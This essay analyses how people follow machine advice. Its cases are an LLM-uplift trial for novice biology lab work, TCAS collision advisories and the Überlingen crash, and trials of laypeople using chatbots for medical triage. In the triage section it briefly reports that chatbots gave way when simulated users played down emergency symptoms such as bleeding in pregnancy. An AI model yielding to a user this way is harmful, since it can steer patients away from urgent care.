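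The raw comparison is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. But the trial is evidence against a very large effect, such as models turning most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It tested only mid-2025 models and people with modest training in using them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answering computer-based biology questions were right about 5% of the time without language models and over 17% of the time with them. That is more than a threefold improvement, compared with an estimated 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory study. The two studies set different tasks, so the gap does not cleanly measure how much difficulty the physical work adds. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a model's test scores, or even those of a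 novice using the model, as a forecast of what the novice can do at a bench.

Novices' clumsiness seems to explain part of the gap. Participants did so badly in a preliminary exercise on measuring small volumes accurately that Hong and colleagues introduced an easier standard on the second day so that people could move on. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with language models put it ahead of any single model. Laboratory work involves a lot of tacit knowledge, skill that people have but find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Video conveys this kind of skill much better than written description does.

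Growing cells was supposed to be a prime example of tacit knowledge, which people normally learn from someone experienced at their side. Yet over half of the internet group managed it without anyone to teach them in person. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed. Hands-on skill was evidently less of a barrier to growing cells than the experts had thought.

Participants had more trouble with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, and here the advice was often wrong. People with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, but got the materials right at about the same rate. Novices could not check the advice, and its errors would have hurt the results of even a participant with perfect technique.

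So the low completion rate has at least two causes, and the trial was not designed to separate them. Participants also chose which tasks to work on and had to finish some before starting others, which makes it even harder to tell what held them back. The trial therefore does not prove that hands-on skill protects against misuse.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to think the models helped them less, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Frustration and effort were similar in the two groups, so opinions probably didn't diverge just because the work wore one group down. Those without models may have imagined an adviser that could identify what was going wrong at the bench.

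### Why clumsiness may not protect for long

Dangerous instructions do less harm if people cannot carry them out. The low success rate in the trial is partly reassuring, because malicious operators would face the same difficulties as well-meaning ones. They would also have a harder task outside the trial, which provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues nevertheless warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

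One reason is that the wrong advice about materials was a fault in the models, which developers can correct even if users' manual skills don't improve. The models that participants used are all more than a year old now. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems released since the trial make considerably fewer errors in some of the relevant work.

Novices also improve, and with more time some of the participants' progress might have turned into completed work. They had eight weeks and as many attempts as they wanted, and the clearest sign that language models helped was that people got further and, on one task, got there sooner. A low success rate also offers limited reassurance if many people try. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 66%. This calculation is only illustrative, since few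 people have access to an equipped laboratory and the trial's tasks fell short of a complete project.

The adviser may also become better able to see the work. Some cockpit warning systems already monitor how the aircraft responds to their advice, and a camera could in principle do something similar at a workbench. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which overlays guidance on what a person sees, might convey skills that text cannot. Such a system could have told Suchman's user that she had two more pages in her hand.

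Photographs alone do not seem to be enough. About 60% of the language-model group uploaded images during the trial, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who used the models more in general. Participants chose how much to use the models, so these comparisons could hide a real benefit if those who were struggling asked for more help. But unlike a continuous view, a photograph requires the novice to decide when to take it and what to point the camera at, and someone who has not noticed an error has no particular reason to photograph it.

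## Collision warnings in the cockpit

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. It recalculates every second from the measured movements of both aircraft, so if a pilot follows the advice badly, the next calculation takes that into account. TCAS II is not AI in the modern sense, because engineers wrote its rules by hand, but as with AI advice, a computer recommends an action and a person carries it out. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the agency that coordinates European air traffic control. Flight recorders and radar have captured in unusual detail how pilots respond to the advice.

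### Two aircraft and two opposite instructions

TCAS II sends a radio signal to other aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. The system uses a series of replies to predict when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be vertically then. At high altitude, a recorded voice announces "traffic, traffic" when the closest approach is 48 seconds away. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and marks the right range of vertical speeds in green on an instrument.

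When both aircraft need an advisory, the two systems coordinate over a data link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The systems never advise a turn, because their bearing measurements are too imprecise. According to EUROCONTROL, only one crew receives an advisory in 80% of cases, and both do in 16%. So in most encounters, if the crew that receives the advisory does nothing, the other aircraft is not manoeuvring to compensate.

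The designers assumed that a pilot starts to manoeuvre within five seconds, changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of $g$ (the acceleration due to gravity), and then holds 1,500 feet per minute. If the system later strengthens its advice, they assumed a response within only 2.5 seconds, with an acceleration of up to 0.35 $g$ and a vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute.

For a pilot who starts in level flight, responds after $d$ seconds and accelerates at $a$ until reaching vertical speed $v$, the change in height after $t$ seconds is

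$$h = v\left(t - d - \frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

Here $v$ is 25 feet per second and $a$ is about 8 feet per second squared. With a five-second delay, the aircraft moves about 710 feet in the 35 seconds available. Each further second of delay reduces this distance by only 25 feet, so a slow pilot still gets most of the benefit. A pilot who goes the wrong way does much more harm, because he closes the gap that the other crew is trying to open.

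### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS II, and the two systems issued their advisories at the same moment. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people aboard died. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

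One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and was doing the work of several people. His colleague was on a rest break, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller on duty was also handling a delayed Airbus on a different radio frequency, so he had to move between two workstations. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alarm had gone off about two minutes before the collision, tried to phone him eleven times but could not get through.

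| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot starts to descend | "Descend, descend"; the crew respond within about two seconds |
| 33 | A copilot points out the advisory to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller "is guiding us down" | |
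| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 22 | Still descending | "Increase descent"; the crew comply |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | "Increase climb"; the copilot points this out too | Still descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The copilot who twice pointed out the advisory had no official role on the flight and sat behind the others. The Tupolev's crew nearly stopped descending. Six seconds after the first advisory, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. One second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot soon pushed the column forward again.

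The crew trusted a person over a machine, which is the reverse of automation bias. They had some reason to, since the controller had begun his instruction seven seconds before the advisory and had told them it was because of crossing traffic. He also told them the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, which may have suggested a second aircraft that their display did not show.

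The written rules would not have quickly settled whether to follow TCAS or the controller. One chapter of the Tupolev's manual described careful lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another chapter prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow it when the two conflicted. The BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

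The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had studied the theory and the equipment, but their company had no simulator with TCAS, and neither of the pilots at the controls had ever followed a real advisory.

If both crews had responded as the designers assumed, each aircraft would have moved about 740 feet in the 36 seconds after the advisories, leaving them nearly 1,500 feet apart. The controller's late instruction would probably also have worked if neither aircraft had carried TCAS. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The crews could have relied on either TCAS or the controller, provided they both chose the same one.

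After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities ruled that TCAS takes precedence over controllers, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). Under current guidance from IATA, the airlines' association, pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

The rule gives pilots very little room to verify an advisory. A pilot may refuse one that would endanger the aircraft, but EUROCONTROL's guide warns against refusing one because it seems unnecessary or because the other aircraft is in sight. The aircraft in sight may be the wrong one, or its crew may be about to respond to an advisory of their own. With about half a minute left and another crew responsible for half of the plan, a pilot who stops to check an advisory is more likely to undermine a correct one than to catch an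 error.

### Reversing the advice when one crew does not comply

A rule about whom to obey does not help once a crew has gone the wrong way. Version 7.0 of TCAS II, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could reverse its advice during an encounter, but it failed to do so when both aircraft were climbing or descending together and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. At Überlingen, its advice to both crews therefore became more urgent but never changed direction.

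A similar conflict had occurred near Yaizu in Japan the year before Überlingen, with an older version of the system. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend while the crew of a DC-10 followed the system's advisory to descend. The pilots avoided a collision with abrupt last-moment manoeuvres that injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft. EUROCONTROL counts eight more cases of this kind in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen.

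When Version 7.1 detects that two aircraft are still converging vertically despite the advice, it reverses the advisory for the complying crew and gives the other crew one that fits what they are already doing, such as "maintain vertical speed". It does not reverse within ten seconds of the first advisory, because the pilot may just be slow, or in the last four seconds, when a pilot would have little chance of responding properly.

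At Überlingen these limits would have left a window of 22 seconds. If, 20 seconds before the collision, the system had told the Boeing's crew to climb and they had taken five seconds to start, I calculate that they would have passed roughly 700 feet above the Tupolev. This assumes the Tupolev continued down at 1,800 feet per minute. The new plan would not have needed the Tupolev's crew to change anything, but it would have relied on the Boeing's crew to obey an abrupt change of direction.

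### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

The other main change in version 7.1 addressed mistakes by pilots who were trying to comply. Version 7.0 sometimes told pilots to slow their climb or descent to no more than 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. The voice announced all of these limits as "adjust vertical speed, adjust". Pilots had to read the instrument to find out which way to adjust and by how much, and some climbed or descended faster instead of slower. EUROCONTROL's guide cites a study that found 15 such reversals in French airspace in 2004 and 2005.

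Those pilots had misunderstood the advice, whereas the crew at Überlingen understood "climb" and chose to obey someone else. Telling the pilots who misunderstood to comply more strictly would not have helped, because they thought they were complying.

Version 7.1 replaced the whole group of advisories with "level off, level off", which always calls for a vertical speed of zero. This is sometimes a bigger change than safety requires, so in theory the new advice is slightly worse. EUROCONTROL accepts this drawback because pilots level off routinely and the new wording makes the required manoeuvre clear. Some pilots had also flown through their assigned altitude while following the older advisories, which could set off an advisory in another aircraft. Levelling off at once should make that rarer.

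The new instruction to "level off" can also mislead pilots, because they usually level off at a round-numbered flight level. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, therefore explains that they should level off promptly and not wait until they reach the next such level.

When EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, consulted on making version 7.1 mandatory, Boeing agreed that the reversal logic brought some safety benefit but asked for the version to be optional while the industry looked for a better solution to unwanted and ambiguous advisories. EASA refused, citing incorrect responses that had already occurred in Europe. Version 7.1 became mandatory for larger aircraft there in December 2015.

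### How often pilots follow the advice

The best recent evidence is EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS Mode Selection and Serviceability* (2021), which used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* describes the results from nine million flight hours, in which pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases they manoeuvred in the opposite direction or failed to follow the advice. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

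These numbers are alarming, but they depend heavily on when compliance is measured. EUROCONTROL's guide charts it at 8 and 12 seconds after the advisory. A pilot who starts in level flight and does exactly what the designers assumed needs five seconds to respond and another three to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so he is only just complying at eight seconds. The 38% presumably refers to the eight-second mark. Drozdowski and Michalski report a marked improvement at 12 seconds, though pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

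Slowness explains only part of the low compliance. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even with a generous margin for error, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

The choice of measure matters just as much in experiments. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A brief lapse barely affects the first number but counts as a failure in the second. An earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, reported by Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The two studies may have counted different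 things, so it would be risky to infer from the newer one that pilots have become worse.

None of the incidents in that earlier sample led to an accident. Most failures to comply are harmless because TCAS II has no information about what the autopilot is about to do, so it can issue advisories when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway. If one aircraft is climbing fast towards 30,000 feet and another is descending fast towards 31,000, the system may predict a collision even though both are about to level off. Most advisories occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, and pilots and controllers often regard them as a nuisance. A pilot who ignores such an advisory sees the other aircraft pass safely, and may conclude that his own judgement was reliable. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, nobody can tell a needless advisory from a necessary one until someone analyses the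 data afterwards.

The 2021 study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. *TCAS RA Survey*, which drew on pilots involved in such events, found that pilots had practised the more demanding manoeuvres, in which one aircraft crosses the other's altitude, only around 30% of the time. But only about 5% of the pilots reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training cannot explain most of the failures. Better training may still help. Pritchett and Fleming found their training programme effective, whereas changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

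### Computing advice for a pilot who may respond late

If pilots often differ from the standard pilot in the designers' rules, the designers could instead change the rules. Since 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II. Its advice comes from a large table of numbers that a computer calculates beforehand using dynamic programming. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) developed this approach in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, a report for the FAA.

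Dynamic programming works backwards. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it gives a collision a very high cost. It then finds the best advice for every possible situation one second earlier, uses those answers to find the best advice two seconds earlier, and so on. In symbols, the lowest expected cost from situation $s$ at time $t$ is

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') \right]$$

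where $a$ is the advice, which may be to do nothing, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of giving it, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that situation $s'$ follows one second later. Alerts and reversals have costs of their own, so the system avoids them when the danger is slight. During a flight, it estimates how likely each possible combination of positions and speeds is, because its sensors are imperfect, and looks up the best advice in the table.

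$P$ accounts for the pilot's behavior, since the situation that follows a "climb" alert depends on whether the pilot has started climbing. Earlier versions of the method assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that departures from this assumption can make flight less safe, and they extend the method to treat pilot responses as probabilistic.

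In an invented example, one aircraft is flying level and another is climbing towards it, 30 seconds from their closest approach. There is a 90% chance that the climbing aircraft will level off safely within 15 seconds. If it does not, the two will collide unless the pilot of the level aircraft starts climbing at least 10 seconds before the closest approach. An alert carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 1,000. The system can advise the pilot to climb now, which leaves 20 seconds to start, or wait 15 seconds and advise a climb only if the danger remains, which leaves five seconds.

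| How the pilot responds | Expected cost of advising now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always starts after exactly 5 seconds | 1.0 | 0.1 | Wait |
| Has a 20% chance of starting in each second | 2.2 | 32.9 | Advise now |
| Starts after 5 seconds in 70% of cases, never in 30% | 31.0 | 30.1 | Wait |
| Never responds | 101.0 | 100.1 | Wait |

In the second row the pilot still takes five seconds on average, but he has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of not starting within five seconds and only about a 1% chance ($0.8^{20}$) of not starting within 20. Waiting does little harm if the pilot is perfectly regular but a lot of harm if he is irregular, so a designer who used only the average delay would choose the wrong advice.

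Advising earlier does not help with outright refusal, because a pilot who ignores 30% of advisories does so whether they come early or late. If the pilot never responds, giving no advice has the lowest penalty in this example, 100, but it does not help anyone aboard. The useful response is to change the advice to the other aircraft, as the reversals in version 7.1 do. Advice that people follow only part of the time raises the same issue in many other fields.

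The example also assumes that a pilot responds the same way however many unnecessary alerts he gets. Advising now means that nine alerts in ten turn out to be unnecessary, and real pilots may respond less readily after a run of these. The penalty on each alert can serve as a proxy for this effect, and ACAS X's designers do try to limit unnecessary alerts, partly so that pilots will accept the system. But choosing the right penalty requires knowing how much an unnecessary alert weakens the response to a necessary one later, which is hard to measure.

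In March 2025, Europe approved the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. EUROCONTROL's guide, published the following month, gave no date for the first flights with it in Europe because some components still needed approval.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Another remedy is to automate the response. IATA's guidance has pilots switch off the autopilot and fly the advisory themselves, but Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot, which carries out the climb or descent while the crew monitor it. *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011), from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, found in a trial in Toulouse that the automatic response began within four seconds, compared with the five seconds that the designers of TCAS II had allowed pilots.

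When an autopilot flies the advisory, its steadier response matters more than the second or so it saves. It does not misread the advisory, pull too hard or go the wrong way because a controller has just given a different instruction. In the example above, where the pilot responds irregularly, an autopilot would let the warning system wait until the danger was clearer and so give fewer needless alerts.

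This remedy is also taking effect gradually. In September 2021, 33% of Airbus A330s and 31% of the A320 family flew with the automatic mode enabled. When EUROCONTROL published its 2025 guide, the mode was not yet available on aircraft with ACAS X, so their pilots would still have to follow the improved advice by hand.

With this mode engaged, TCAS is no longer purely advisory, because the aircraft can start a manoeuvre before anyone has approved it. The pilots can still intervene, and *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, a position paper from the pilots' federation IFALPA, requires that they keep the option of flying the advisory by hand. EUROCONTROL's guide lists false advisories among TCAS's known anomalies, including some in which the system mistakes its own aircraft for a threat. The ability to intervene is valuable in such cases, but it also lets a crew overrule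 a correct advisory.

Pritchett and Fleming's results suggest that this is a real difficulty. Automatic responses increased the proportion of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced compliance when the advice was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have distrusted this manoeuvre and taken over when they saw their own aircraft heading towards the one it was supposed to avoid.

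Airbus's system might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen. It flies the manoeuvre only if the autopilot is on, and otherwise displays guidance for the pilot to follow. The Tupolev's crew switched off the part of the autopilot that controls climb and descent in the same second that the advisory to climb began, because they had already decided to obey the controller.

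## Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache must describe it, then read several paragraphs and decide what in them matters, usually without medical training. A collision warning, by contrast, is two or three words long and comes from a system that has measured the danger itself. The chatbot's answer may determine whether the person sees a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on where to seek care, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF. In it, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

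### A trial with ten imaginary illnesses

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people decide what to do about an illness with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness in everyday life and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

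Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves as the patient in one or two of these scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

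Each group gave 600 answers. In each answer, the participant named a course of action and the medical conditions they thought were relevant to it. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without any participant in between, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

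| How often someone or something named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group, which did not use a chatbot, named a relevant condition in 47% of answers, according to *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, heise's news report on the trial. People who used a chatbot did worse, although the chatbots had far more medical knowledge than they did. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities.

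On average, the models named a correct condition 94.9% of the time alone but about 69% of the time in conversation, a loss of 26 percentage points. Participants lost at least another 34 points by not keeping a correct condition that had appeared on their screens. They therefore kept at most about half of the correct suggestions. The true share is probably lower, since some participants must have thought of a correct condition that the model had missed.

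If better questioning had brought the models back up to 94.9% in conversation, but participants had still kept only half of the correct suggestions, they would have named a relevant condition about 48% of the time, roughly as often as the control group. If the models had done no better but participants had kept every correct suggestion, the figure would have been 69%. This calculation is crude, because a better-informed model might also give clearer answers that people are more likely to accept. But it suggests that getting more information out of users would not have been enough.

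Participants had trouble choosing partly because the models gave them wrong options as well as right ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done nearly as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The 94.9% figure may slightly overstate the models' ability. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, so a longer list had a better chance, and a model asked for all the relevant conditions may well list more than a person would. Comparing the chatbot users with the control group is fairer, because both were people answering the same question.

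Alone, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. All three groups of chatbot users chose it less than 44.2% of the time, and their results were not significantly different from the control group's. Much of the error came from the advice itself, since a participant who copied the models' own choices exactly would still have been wrong 44% of the time. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care.

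Bean and colleagues conclude on their website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The results for naming a condition fit that conclusion, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to people's decisions about where to seek care, which probably matter more to a patient's health.

### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One participant assigned the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

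Patients often don't know which symptoms are important, so doctors interview them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctors had already reached their final diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. A chatbot that relies on users to volunteer the facts loses much of the benefit of an interview.

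Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill quickly, to GPT-4o. Their descriptions were very similar, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an example of the models' inconsistency. However, only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main signs that distinguish such a bleed from a migraine. The first participant left this out, and the model did not ask about it. Even without that information, the advice to lie down was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

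In two conversations, the model first made correct suggestions, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, it recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The way participants asked questions also shaped the answers. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a piece of information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. A third, whose scenario described the pain of a kidney stone, steered Llama 3 away from a misinterpretation and reached the right conclusion.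 Ordinary users can therefore check a model's answers, though this does not seem to have been common.

People also show these habits outside trials with paid participants. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations in which people asked chatbots for health information, found that some users gave incomplete context and some asked leading questions. Leading questions can lead a chatbot to agree with whatever the user already believes.

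### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. The models nearly always scored higher than their users. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. The exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios users found hard.

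An exam question leaves out most of the steps that went wrong in the trial. The question's writer has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in medical terms, and the candidate picks from a short list of answers. A high score shows that the model can get from those facts to the diagnosis, but not whether a worried person will supply the facts or recognise the diagnosis in a long reply.

A more realistic test has one language model play the patient and consult another. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations, always with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. They were also unnaturally uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose correctly or none did.

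The researchers then checked whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. The link was weak for the course of action. If simulated patients consulting GPT-4o scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people using GPT-4o would score only about 10 points higher. There was no link for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

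The simulated patients probably had too easy a task. They had a written scenario and instructions to put it into everyday words without inventing symptoms, so they were unlikely to act like someone who was bored or who already blamed the symptoms on stress. They were also in effect one patient repeated 300 times, whereas the trial had 1,298 different people.

Even so, researchers continue to use simulated patients, which are cheap and put nobody at risk. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots for emergency triage, used the newer GPT-5.2 to play the patient. Simulated patients can at least expose some faults in a chatbot. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports one that resembles the problem with leading questions. Triage chatbots correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, then backed down when the simulated user played down the symptoms. In tests for a deployment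 in Kenya, the chatbot at first kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After developers changed both its instructions and the software around the model, it did so in all nine.

User feedback would probably not have revealed this fault, because people tend to rate agreeable replies more highly. Someone who has just decided that a symptom is not serious will find a chatbot's agreement helpful.

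### Few trials with newer models

Nobody in Bean and colleagues' trial was ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Real patients can feel where the pain is, can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, and have a much better reason to be thorough than the £2.25 each participant received. But fear and pain could make them describe their symptoms less well. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results might differ for rare ones.

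The trial also ended once participants had decided what to do. None had to get to a hospital, take a medicine or remember a second dose, so the results exclude errors people make in carrying out such steps.

The three models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks. They do not settle whether better models would help the people using them or only widen the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores.

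Besides better models, a different kind of tool might help. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with a symptom-assessment app, which typically takes the user through a series of questions. The app raised laypeople's accuracy in deciding what care they needed from 53.2% to 64.5%, while accuracy with the language model stayed at about 55%. One explanation is that the app's questions prompt users for information, so it depends less on what they think to mention.

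A chatbot could ask users for missing context before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) studied people who brought their own health questions and found that they valued a chatbot that did this, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. That removes the worry that impatient users will give up if a chatbot asks more questions, although users may like a conversation without making a better decision after it.

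At least one trial has been much larger. In Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people used either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search between April and July 2025. Its design has an advantage over Bean and colleagues' because it compares each person's decision with that person's first guess. The results do not seem to be public yet.

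Another recent trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), gave people a chatbot to help them prepare for their own appointments. Their conversations produced a summary with questions to ask at the visit. This use is safer because a clinician will still see the patient, but the trial provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot to decide whether to see a clinician at all.

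### Newer models without any users

The best-known tests of 2026 models on medical triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) involve no human users. One began as a reply to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI introduced in January 2026. For that study, doctors wrote 60 cases from 21 medical fields, according to Dennstädt's *ChatGPT Health*. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that the service underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

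Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this percentage comes from 64 answers to variants of only four cases. Two cases were about asthma attacks and two were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The original prompts also told the service to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions.

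In the first version of their reply, in March 2026, they argued that newer models did better with messages written the way patients write. They have since added a second experiment and no longer make this as a general claim. The second experiment gave all 60 original cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four formats.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Underrated, four emergency cases |
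|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

All the underrated answers behind the 50% scored only one level too low, as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and most were more urgent than that. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then had to reduce each answer to a single letter. A doctor who reviewed a small sample of the answers judged most of them safe.

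Requiring the models to answer with a letter did not always improve their scores. In the first experiment, which used different cases, three models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text answers but chose the matching letter in only 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts. Scores on such tests therefore depend heavily on the answer format, even when no patient has to read the answer.

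In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on information that the model lacked and the patient would have to find out. That is often good medical practice, but it gives the patient more to do. Someone with possible ketoacidosis has to take a reading correctly, compare it with a threshold and act on the result. A badly taken reading could lead the patient to do the wrong thing, just as a badly performed test could mislead technicians following a repair program. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test whether patients would manage these steps. They think the most important missing experiment is one in which the models can ask their questions and receive scripted answers, but this would still leave out the human user.

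### Table salt and sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the treating doctors, describes a 60-year-old man who acted on a chatbot's answer for months, which a trial that ends with a decision cannot show. The man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

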